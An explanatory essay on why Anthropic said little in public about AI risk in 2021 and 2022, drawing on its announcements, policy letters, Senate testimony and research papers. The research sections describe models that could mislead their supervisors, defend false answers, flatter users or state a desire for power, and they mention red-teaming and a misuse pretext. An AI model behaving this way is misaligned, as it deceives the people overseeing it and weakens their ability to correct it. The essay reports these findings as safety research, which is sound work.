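# Why Anthropic said little in public about AI risk in 2021 and 2022

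## What was Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, and in what sense was it quiet?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot Claude. Seven people from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, founded it in early 2021. They thought that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe for a society or for all of humanity through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as having built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and having since become a public company worth $1 trillion.

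Risk messaging is what a company tells the general public about the dangers of AI, as distinct from what it writes for researchers or tells officials. Anthropic did very little of it in its first two years. The company published research papers, but it did not set out its beliefs at length for general readers until it published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. Why the people running Anthropic waited two years to state those beliefs depends partly on what kind of company it was and partly on what exactly they were quiet about.

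### The departure from OpenAI

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably involve less product development and more research. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product only that year. Anthropic's other founders were Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. By June 2021 at least eleven OpenAI veterans had joined, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, gives seven founders and seven more who came soon after.

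This group had built some of the technology that worried it. In its first announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020 as the most powerful language model to date, and the work on scaling laws that made such a model look worth its cost. The list also included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper on practical ways learning systems go wrong, and *Learning from Human Preferences*, which used people's comparisons of a system's outputs to train it.

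Accounts of the split differ. In a Financial Times report from May 2021, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, two people familiar with the matter traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. One person who spoke with Dario Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei declined to comment on that. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Daniela Amodei preferred to say that the founders were running towards something rather than away from something.

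These accounts can all be true. Founders have reasons to be diplomatic about a former employer, and the less flattering accounts come from anonymous sources. The parting was courteous in public. OpenAI published Dario Amodei's thanks to Altman and his remark that everyone there shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

The founders gave their own explanation a year later in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Dario Amodei said they had been pursuing "scaling plus safety" at OpenAI as one bet inside a larger organisation. They came to want an organisation that made every strategic decision with that bet in mind. Contrary Research quotes him on the two ideas behind that bet, that more computing power keeps making models better and that computing power alone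 does not give a model good values.

### What "scaling plus safety" meant

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word in a piece of text. It can write an essay or answer a question by predicting one word after another. Its makers feed enormous amounts of text through a neural network, a web of simple calculations with billions of numbers called parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusts to improve the predictions. They do not write rules of grammar or tables of facts into the program. Nobody can read the finished numbers and see why the model gave one answer rather than another, which is why Olah told Perrigo that researchers grow these systems rather than create them directly.

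A drawback of this training method is that it rewards text that resembles what a person would write, whether or not it is true. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that a model asked for the mayor of Paris may simply produce a French-sounding name if the answer was not in its training data. Developers also cannot check everything in advance. Hundreds of users might talk to a model for days before one asked about cricket, and until then nobody would know whether it had learned the game well, learned nothing about it or learned nonsense.

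Researchers measure a model's prediction errors with a number called the loss. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. As a rough illustration, Amodei said that each doubling of the model's size takes 0.1 off the loss. (In the published laws, each doubling removes a fixed percentage, not a fixed amount.) The smoothness of the curve matters commercially because it lets a laboratory and its rivals estimate beforehand how much a larger training run will lower the loss.

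Particular skills improve less smoothly. In Amodei's example, a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the sum right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. This jump was hard to predict from the overall loss. Amodei thought it was a useful small-scale analogy for an old worry that AI systems might change very fast as they approached human ability, but he added that the analogy might be wrong.

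Amodei did not think that size alone would produce general intelligence. He pointed out that most of the chess material on the internet comes from amateurs, so a model that imitated it perfectly would not play like a champion. He expected other training methods to matter too, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But developers would want to scale up whatever methods worked.

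Alignment, the "safety" half of the bet, is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The argument for expecting catastrophe without it is roughly that AI systems will keep growing more capable until they surpass people at most tasks, and by then they will act in the world with a good deal of independence. If their training has left them with aims that differ from what people want, they may do something terrible that nobody can stop. Amodei, who gave the Future of Life Institute a version of this argument, remarked that it has many steps and called it "at least potentially legitimate". A sceptic can reject any of those steps. Misuse is a simpler danger because it doesn't require the model to have the wrong aims. For example, a model that refuses to help rob a bank may comply when the user claims to be writing a character in a video game.

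Anthropic planned to train large models and do safety research on them, on the theory that some problems appear only at that scale. Daniela Amodei described capabilities research, the work of making AI better at tasks in general, as the central pillar of the company, with safety research winding around it. Anthropic deliberately pursued several approaches to safety. If two unrelated methods each miss 10 per cent of a model's bad outputs, only 1 per cent gets past both. More gets through if the methods have the same blind spots, so the company wanted methods that differed as much as possible.

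A company that builds powerful models in order to study them also adds to race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and take less care because a rival may get there first. Dario Amodei's answer in 2022 was to stay reasonably close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, without trying to build far bigger ones than everyone else. That was the stated policy during the quiet years, though it is unclear whether a company can hold that position for long.

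### A small company with an unusual legal form

Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic had about 35 employees in March 2022 and that it most needed engineers. Its policy team was one and a half people. Anthropic put its staff at around 40 when it announced its second funding round that spring, and Perrigo puts the number at roughly 50 that summer. The company had no product on the market. Some of the staff identified as effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and that took AI catastrophe seriously early on. Several of the first funders also had ties to the movement, so a fair part of the company's circle already believed the danger was real. According to a company spokesperson, the Amodeis have never called themselves effective altruists.

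The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Daniela Amodei gave the example of the company building a language model, judging it unsafe and wanting to do more research before releasing it. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation might sue over the lost income, but the directors of a public benefit corporation would have good legal protection.

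She also said that the public mission would take priority if it ever conflicted with profit, which goes further than the legal duty does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Outside checks were also limited. AI Business noted that a Delaware company of this type must report to its stockholders every other year on the public benefit, but that nobody audits or certifies the result. The legal form therefore allowed Anthropic's directors to hold back a product or pass up publicity, but didn't require them to.

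### Three kinds of quiet

People who call the early Anthropic quiet may mean any of three things.

In one sense, Anthropic was quiet about danger, because it said almost nothing to newspaper readers and voters about the risks of AI. The founders did not hide their concern, and they discussed catastrophe when an interviewer asked. But the interviewer in March 2022 worked for an institute devoted to such risks, and Dario Amodei assumed that most of the listeners already knew the argument.

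Anthropic also said little about what its models could do, which is separate from saying little about risk. A company could easily warn about AI every week without disclosing how good its own systems were, and plenty of companies promote their systems without giving such warnings. In the same interview, Amodei said that labs should not stir up excitement about giant models or the latest advances. That summer Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and kept it in-house. The information it withheld would have interested competitors and investors at least as much as the public.

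Anthropic was also quiet about itself and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. "We are relatively low key," he told the Future of Life Institute when the host asked where people could follow the company's work. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most of the world had no idea that Anthropic was a competitor.

Each kind of quiet could have its own cause, so evidence about one may not apply to the others. Fear of setting off a race is a good reason to keep a strong chatbot private, but a much less obvious reason not to publish an essay on why AI might be dangerous. A wish to avoid distraction might keep a chief executive out of the newspapers without affecting either decision. The three kinds also didn't all end at the same time. Anthropic published its views on danger and introduced Claude to the public in March 2023, but when Patel interviewed Dario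 Amodei for the Dwarkesh Podcast that August, the last part of the conversation was still headed "Keeping a low profile".

### Three explanations

According to the caution explanation, Anthropic's leaders said little in public because they took the danger of AI seriously and thought publicity would speed up its development or harm the company's judgement and credibility.

The fundraising explanation is that Anthropic stayed quiet to attract investors, or to avoid alarming them. Large models are expensive to train, and saying little in public suited the people who paid for them.

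The ordinary-practice explanation is that Anthropic was a small research company without a product, so it had no reason to seek attention. This would explain its quiet without any special cause, whatever its founders believed about AI.

### Timeline, December 2020 to March 2023

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure | OpenAI |
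| 3 February 2021 | Anthropic registers in California | AI Business |
| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces a first funding round of $124 million and a focus on research | Anthropic |
| 4 March 2022 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its interview with the Amodeis | Future of Life Institute |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, leads a $580 million round | Singh |
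| Summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training the first Claude and decides not to release it | Perrigo |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX collapses into bankruptcy | Singh |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Singh |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Core views on AI safety* | Anthropic |
| March 2023 | Anthropic formally introduces Claude, after months of testing by partner companies | Singh |

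## What did Anthropic say in public about AI risk in those two years?

Anthropic's founders did speak publicly about AI risk in 2021 and 2022, but in mild terms and to small audiences, and the size of the danger they described depended a good deal on who was listening. In March 2022 Dario Amodei said on a podcast about existential risk that AI might become a threat to humanity. That September his co-founder Jack Clark spoke to senators about biased software and competition from China.

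### The two funding announcements

Anthropic announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million to build "more reliable, general AI systems". It promised research into large systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust". A steerable system does what people direct it to do, an interpretable one lets people work out why it gave a particular answer, and a robust one keeps behaving well in unfamiliar conditions or when someone tries to trick it. Anthropic said its safety work would make large models more reliable, develop tools for looking inside them, and bring human feedback more tightly into how developers build and use them.

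The announcement does not contain the words "catastrophe", "extinction" or "human-level". The closest word is "general", which a specialist might connect with artificial general intelligence but most other readers would probably take to mean versatile. Dario Amodei's statement was about making AI more capable, general and reliable, then deploying it in a way that benefits people.

The second announcement, in April 2022, was more technical. Anthropic reported that it had begun to reverse-engineer small language models, had trained larger ones to be more "helpful and harmless", and had released a dataset so that other laboratories could do the same. It wanted models with better built-in safeguards, and tools to check that they worked. Amodei said the company would study the unpredictable ways in which "capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". He did not say what kind of issue might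 emerge or how bad it could be, though he had explained the worry at length on the podcast a month earlier.

By then the text no longer included the words "general" and "reliable", and it still didn't mention catastrophe. In both announcements, the word "risk" appears only in the name of an investor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

This is weak evidence of deliberate silence, because companies write funding announcements for investors, job applicants and future customers, and seldom use them to warn anyone. The vocabulary is more interesting, because "steerable" and "interpretable" AI would appeal both to someone who feared that AI might escape human control and to a bank that wanted a dependable chatbot. A reader could agree with every sentence in either announcement without learning that the founders feared a catastrophe.

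### The website and the newspapers

The early website used much the same language. Daniela Amodei said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that visitors to the site would find a mission of building steerable, interpretable and reliable AI systems, which she called the boilerplate version. The host, Lucas Perry, introduced Anthropic as believing that today's large, general systems could bring significant benefits but could also be "unpredictable, unreliable, and opaque". In a job listing that AI Business quoted in June 2021, the company described its long-term goals as "steerable, trustworthy AI".

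The money and the break with OpenAI made an easier story for reporters. On the day of the first announcement, the Financial Times published Waters and Kruppa's *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (2021). The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists two more pieces from the same day, a TechCrunch article with "$124M to burn" in its headline and an item by Kelsey Piper in Vox's Future Perfect newsletter.

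Some of the coverage noted the company's emphasis on safety. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) pointed out that OpenAI called itself a "research and deployment" company, while Anthropic used "safety and research". Readers could infer from the label that safety mattered to the founders, but not what kind of accident worried them. AI Business reported that Anthropic thought it important to evaluate AI's potential effects on society. Most of its article was about the founders' careers, Microsoft's influence over OpenAI and the details of public benefit corporations, and it did not mention catastrophe.

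### Three minutes on existential safety

The Amodeis were much more open in their interview with the Future of Life Institute in March 2022. Perry asked whether Anthropic's work included existential safety, meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei answered that the company thought about it and that it was part of its motivation. He outlined the usual argument about powerful systems with the wrong aims, which he said could be "some kind of threat to humanity". The broad argument sounded "kind of plausible" to him and his colleagues, and he thought people should take it seriously because the stakes were so high.

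He said the problem was hard to work on directly, and he was not sure how much value there was in talking about it a lot. But in the last couple of years, he said, researchers had built models with some of the properties that people feared in future systems. These models would respond on any topic, they outperformed people in some narrow ways, and nobody could fully predict them. Anthropic wanted methods that would reduce the harm such models already did and help researchers learn something about more dangerous ones. The podcast's chapter on existential safety takes up about three minutes of a two-hour conversation.

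Most of the remaining time went to current models. Daniela Amodei described how Anthropic tested its models by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Its scientists asked a model how to take over the world, as in the board game Risk, to see whether it might develop a master plan. Outside contractors asked things like which poison to use on an animal. She thought a takeover and a poisoned animal were both terrible outcomes, and that the difference between them showed why a company needs many kinds of people looking for problems.

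She also said that some larger models had, in effect, learned to lie, though they had no intentions. If someone keeps asking a small model the same question, it may ramble off in different directions, while a larger one may keep defending a false answer. She thought this behaviour could be "fairly alarming".

Dario Amodei's examples included a model with neo-Nazi sympathies that nobody had thought to test for, and a medical model that gave the wrong diagnosis. He expected people to use AI for everyday work such as emails and customer surveys, which would introduce small, hard-to-detect biases and errors into the economy. He was also uneasy about how much wealth a few technology companies had accumulated. He said these problems were already serious and would get worse as models grew more powerful unless someone intervened. He also said that the AI systems of the day couldn't improve society,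 and that he wouldn't trust them to do it even if they could.

The two of them also talked about regulation, almost nine months before ChatGPT came out. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had worked at the payments company Stripe, where she was "painfully aware" every day of the checks on financial businesses. She was amazed that AI was still largely unregulated, and hoped standards bodies and trade associations would define what a safe model looks like. Dario Amodei thought laws would work best if they came later and formalised practices that the field had already found to be good.

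Anyone could listen to the interview, so it is hard to argue that the founders concealed what they believed. But it is poor evidence that they wanted the general public to hear about extinction, because Perry raised that subject and Dario Amodei's answer mainly explained why Anthropic worked on something more immediate.

### Letters to Washington

The job of Anthropic's tiny policy team was to turn technical findings into something officials could act on. Daniela Amodei named two projects. One was supporting a framework for managing AI risks at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. The other was helping governments give academic researchers access to large-scale computing.

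As part of the second project, Anthropic responded on 30 September 2021 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), which drew 84 responses. The government was planning a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for academics. Anthropic had several graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models) for each researcher, while researchers at some university laboratories had to share a single GPU among several people. Anthropic suggested that a competitive national resource might eventually have 100,000 advanced GPUs.

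The danger Anthropic described most plainly in this letter was that frontier research was becoming concentrated in a handful of organisations, most of them private companies. It said the research was becoming too expensive for anyone else, and that academics could not properly criticise systems they were unable to rebuild. When the government asked how the scheme could support ethical research, Anthropic suggested having researchers describe the possible harms of their projects, perhaps as a condition of funding. It also suggested developing tests of the resulting systems for robustness, fairness and bias.

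Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the scheme would fail if the research stayed within a small group, and recommended that a significant share of projects publish their code or results. This recommendation seems to conflict with the founders' worry about race dynamics. More computing power and more open publication would give companies more critics, but might also bring more competitors to the frontier, a possibility Anthropic did not discuss.

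Anthropic wrote again on 29 June 2022, in reply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). It now estimated that a 100,000-GPU cluster would cost roughly $4 billion for three years. It asked for an enhanced review of the most computationally demanding projects, covering their potential effects on society, and for shared tests with which developers, researchers and the public could compare models, including on "fairness, bias, and alignment with human values". Alignment was central to the founders' fears about advanced AI, but Anthropic listed it here only as the last of the examples in brackets, and it did not mention catastrophe in either letter.

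### Clark at the Senate

Jack Clark testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2022, shortly after Anthropic had finished training the first Claude and decided to keep it private. The hearing was about American leadership in computing, and Clark shared the panel with specialists in quantum computing, supercomputing and blockchain.

Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the senators that many AI applications had well-documented risks and biases. These were hard to identify, so companies might deploy systems that behaved in inequitable or harmful ways. He cited a study in which outside researchers found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition. He also said that GPT-3's users had discovered it could do some basic programming, which its developers had not anticipated. Clark used such surprises to argue for more testing, while Dario Amodei, on the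 podcast, had treated them as a possible small-scale model of sudden change in far more powerful AI.

Clark's strongest language was about China. He described re-identification, or recognising the same person in footage from different security cameras, as a "powerful and chilling capability", and said Chinese teams had produced 58 per cent of the top papers on it. He also told the committee that the Chinese company Huawei was the first to publicly replicate GPT-3, eleven months after OpenAI's paper.

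Clark wanted the government to track AI progress at home and abroad, partly so that it would know whether the United States was ahead. His other main requests were for public research computing and for NIST to develop more ways of testing AI systems. He compared the assurance he wanted to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. Appealing to national rivalry is in some tension with fearing race dynamics, but it fit the hearing's title. Much of what Clark asked for would also have helped outsiders check the industry's work.

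Clark ended by telling the senators that he had used an AI to write the last few sentences of his statement, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024). In a footnote to the written version, he said that an Anthropic model had produced the conclusion and that he had changed only a few words. He presented the model, two months before ChatGPT was released, as an illustration of how AI was already changing office work.

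### What others told the same officials

In September 2021, researchers at UC Berkeley wrote to NIST about its planned risk framework and named global catastrophes as one of three broad categories of risk. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, told NIST that the first draft of the framework put too little emphasis on catastrophic risks and asked the agency to restore a passage on the subject from an earlier paper.

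NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists the responses the federal agency received to that draft. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute are on the list, but Anthropic is not. Anthropic may still have supported the framework, as Daniela Amodei said it did, because NIST asked for comments more than once and a company can help in other ways.

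The letters about research computing are a harder case, because the government had asked about hardware, access and ethics. Even so, the Centre for the Governance of AI warned in its June 2022 reply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that criminals, propagandists and autocratic governments might misuse models trained on public computers. Both the Centre and Anthropic wanted stricter review of the largest projects, but only the Centre described in any detail what might go wrong. The conventions of government paperwork therefore don't explain why Anthropic was so vague about the worst dangers.

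## What did its research papers say about danger?

Anthropic's researchers described future dangers more specifically in their technical papers than the company did in its letters to officials. They wrote about AI systems that might outperform people at most tasks or deliberately mislead whoever was supervising them. Anthropic later said its motto in this period was "show, don't tell", and most of what it had to show was research papers. Whether an outsider could have learned the founders' fears from these papers depends on how plainly the researchers wrote and who was likely to read technical papers.

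### The assistant as a test case

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the strongest wording in the earliest paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They began by saying that current AI models were hard to understand, predict and control. They thought this could already do significant harm, and that it "might produce truly devastating results" if future systems were more powerful and more widespread, and interacted in ways nobody could foresee. They did not describe what those results would be.

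They instead studied something they could measure. They called an AI "aligned" if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and asked how much of that behaviour simple methods could produce. The simplest was a prompt, which is text that the model processes before the user's question. It consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tried it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using about 200 test questions of their own, each with a better and a worse answer.

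The prompt helped large models most. Without it, toxic language increased with model size. The prompt made small models worse at writing code but made the two largest somewhat better. The models scored highest on the honesty questions, which the researchers found a bit ironic because the same models made up facts in conversation.

Some of the people most worried about alignment expected extremely capable AI to pose a different kind of problem from current models. Askell and colleagues shared that concern, but thought the best place to start was to align the models that already existed. If they and others persistently failed to do this, they wrote, that would be a persuasive argument for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models". This was a notable statement from a company that trained large models, though it takes up only half a sentence in a list of motivations.

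The worry about losing control is clearest in an appendix that starts on page 44. There the researchers considered adding a fourth quality, "handleable", for an AI that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people meant them. They compared this to what others in the field call corrigibility, roughly a system's openness to human correction. They also wrote that full alignment might be impossible to guarantee, so developers would want systems that did limited damage when alignment failed. A specialist would have recognised the fear behind these remarks, but a general reader probably wouldn't have read that far.

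### How a predictable model can surprise its makers

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which appeared in February 2022, had the widest intended audience of the papers. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote it for policymakers, technologists, funders and academics, and published it at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They argued that developers can predict how well a large model will perform overall, but not what it will be able to do.

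The predictable part comes from the scaling laws. The loss (the model's prediction error) follows a power law, *L* = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would lower the loss by about 11 per cent. The rule holds only if the developer also increases the model's size and its training data in the right proportions. Ganguli and colleagues compared these to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the result.

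Their clearest example of an unpredictable ability was three-digit addition, which Dario Amodei also used on the podcast. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 8 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent in the full model, which had 175 billion. A researcher who had tested only the smaller versions would have seen almost no progress as the models grew by several orders of magnitude, and might reasonably have concluded that language models couldn't add.

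Both patterns can hold at once because the loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it. On a test of 1,000 equally weighted skills, a model whose addition score rose from zero to 80 per cent would gain only 0.08 percentage points overall if nothing else changed. If other skills jumped similarly at other model sizes, the overall score could still climb smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

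Some of the abruptness may come from marking a sum as right only when every digit is right. A model with a 20 per cent chance of getting each digit right would get a whole three-digit answer right 0.8 per cent of the time. At 43 per cent per digit that becomes 8 per cent, and at 93 per cent it becomes 80 per cent. A fairly steady improvement per digit would therefore look like a sudden jump in the share of sums answered correctly. This would make the jump less mysterious, but not necessarily less important, because someone who relies on a sum needs the whole answer to be right.

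Abilities other than arithmetic also improved abruptly as models grew. Every version of Google DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would have scored 25, but the version with 280 billion scored 60. In Anthropic's experience, such jumps happened on a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare". Ganguli and colleagues did not know when or why they occurred, and warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. If so, tests on a small model would give false reassurance about a larger one.

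They also showed that a model can have a troubling ability that nobody has thought to look for. They gave their own models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. The researchers had not built the models for this and believed nobody should use them for it. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants. It also reproduced that tool's racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. The language model did so 1.5 times as often when the description left out race and 2.21 times as often when it included race.

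### Why developers would build them anyway

Ganguli and colleagues then asked why anyone would release systems they understood so poorly. The simplest reason was money. Investors in most speculative research put in an open-ended sum for an uncertain return, but scaling laws let a company estimate both the cost of a larger model and how much better it will be. That makes the spending easier to justify inside a large institution. Scientists also wanted large models to study. The last reason was prestige, since an institution could use a large model to advertise its abilities, attract scarce researchers or support national pride.

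They thought developers were already acting on these incentives. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, organisations in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced models of similar size or larger. The computing power used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, while the universities' share of such work had fallen sharply. There were no agreed standards for releasing a model safely. "We are, in a sense, building the plane as it is taking off," they wrote. They expected many more developers to build ever-larger models over the next few years and to have strong reasons to release them despite the possible harm.

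This comes close to a public account of race dynamics. It is also useful evidence about the company's silence, because the paper dates from the quiet period. Anthropic's researchers, including both Amodeis and Jack Clark, had endorsed the view that impressive announcements benefit the developers who make them and that predictable progress attracts investment. That view gave them a reason to avoid showing off their own model but less reason to avoid discussing the danger, and they discussed a good deal of it in this paper.

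Anthropic's researchers made moderate proposals, and did not suggest a pause or a limit on the size of models. They wanted governments to give academics more computing power, and pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider had cost $5 billion while a model like GPT-3 cost perhaps $1 million to $10 million to train. They wanted developers to get better at red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does, and to publish what they learned. They suggested that companies could try new forms of oversight, such as electing board members to represent civil society or academia, and that governments could pay for monitoring and support independent audits. They also proposed better testing tools and a systematic study of abrupt jumps in what models can do.

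In a footnote, they addressed a problem that Anthropic had not discussed in its 2021 letter to the White House. Giving academics more computing power means more groups can build risky systems, which they acknowledged could make it harder for developers to coordinate on safety. But they thought the extra danger was small, because the number of companies was growing anyway and universities had much less incentive to release commercial products.

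Anthropic's researchers said least about the worst outcomes in the paper they wrote for the broadest readership. Its main text does not mention a catastrophe or a loss of human control. Its examples of harm are biased predictions, abusive language, false statements, leaked personal data and disinformation.

### Training a safer assistant

In April 2022 Anthropic published a method that it hoped would make its assistant safer. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), people hired online for small tasks talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one.

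The researchers used these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score replies. Askell and colleagues had defined the training error for each pair of replies as log(1 + *e*<sup>*r*(bad) − *r*(good)</sup>), where *r* is the score. The error is 0.69 if the two replies score the same, 0.13 if the better one scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training pushes the better reply's score up and the worse one's down. They then trained the assistant to write replies that earn high scores.

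This made the assistants with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters less harmful and improved their results on most standard tests of ability, while small models got worse. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, but Bai and colleagues urged caution about that result because many of the questions were easy. When one of the researchers asked the assistant whether five was greater than seven, it answered yes. When the researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, the assistant gave a muddled explanation that ended by calling five the smaller number.

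The researchers also acknowledged the method's limits. Human raters cannot penalise mistakes they don't notice, so the training might stop working as errors became subtler. The researchers worried that it made models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that would emerge in less obvious situations. They wrote that the harm from mistakes "may grow immensely" as AI became more powerful and widespread. They argued that companies should share their alignment data openly and keep it separate from their commercial data, because secrecy about safety could leave everyone less safe.

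Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, along with a dataset of 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models produce harmful output. It was harder to get harmful output from larger models trained on human feedback than from smaller ones, but the other types of model did not show that trend. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice, and the researchers expected the range to widen as AI improved. Again, they wrote mostly about problems that already existed.

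### Supervising something that knows more than you

The papers from the last two months of 2022 were about a harder problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* how people could supervise an AI that was better than they were at a task. They wanted methods that would work even where "models are acting intentionally to mislead us". Of the dangers in these papers, this is the closest to what Dario Amodei had described on the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

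Nobody could test this directly, because no such AI existed. So Bowman and colleagues chose tasks on which a model knew more than an ordinary person but less than an expert. Non-experts had to get good answers out of the unreliable model without an expert's help, and the researchers compared those answers with the correct ones. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words.

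| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, which is encouraging but narrow evidence. The researchers started with only ten participants and excluded two who beat the model unaided. The rest saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible when supervising a system on a problem with no known answer. Some of them also accepted false but plausible claims from the model and were highly confident in the result. Bowman and colleagues did not think their method was good enough for high-stakes use.

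A month later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described an attempt to have AI do some of the supervising. The researchers wanted assistants to stay helpful, honest and harmless even as some AI abilities "reach or exceed human-level performance". They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model use them to criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, criticised this as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, and wrote a new reply advising against it. The researchers trained the model on such rewritten replies. They then had an AI compare pairs of replies using the principles, which produced 182,831 judgements about harm that no person had to make.

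Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones that were about equally helpful. It also explained its refusals where the earlier assistants had given evasive answers, though too much training made it preachy. Bai and colleagues pointed out that the approach depended on the supervising AI keeping up with the AI it supervised and having the right aims. They also warned that easier supervision could lead developers to release systems that people had not properly tested or even observed, with "unforeseen failure modes".

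Anthropic's researchers published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* the same month. They used language models to write tests for other language models, which let them look for far more kinds of behaviour than people could test by hand. In March 2023, Anthropic listed ways in which AI had already departed from its makers' intentions. The most recent additions were sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and "a stated desire for power". A model that states such a desire may only be imitating its training data, but an old fear about advanced AI had become something researchers could measure.

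Another line of research, mechanistic interpretability, tried to reverse-engineer the calculations inside neural networks, much as a programmer might work out what a program does without its source code. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that this might help explain abrupt jumps in ability. It could matter even more if alignment proved difficult, since people who can read a model's workings don't have to rely on its behaviour alone. Anthropic later called interpretability perhaps the best bet in scenarios where alignment is fairly hard.

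### What a journalist could have learned

Over the year, the risk language became less severe but more specific. The most severe phrase, "truly devastating results", is in the introduction to the earliest paper, which doesn't explain how such results would come about. By November 2022 the researchers were naming a mechanism, an AI that knows more than its supervisors and misleads them, but they presented it as a research problem and did not say what would follow if nobody solved it. Readers had to combine the two to understand what the founders actually feared.

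A science journalist who knew the field could have accurately reported that Anthropic's researchers expected AI to exceed human abilities, did not know how to supervise it when it did, and thought the results might be devastating. The papers were free to read, and the relevant sentences are mostly in the introductions.

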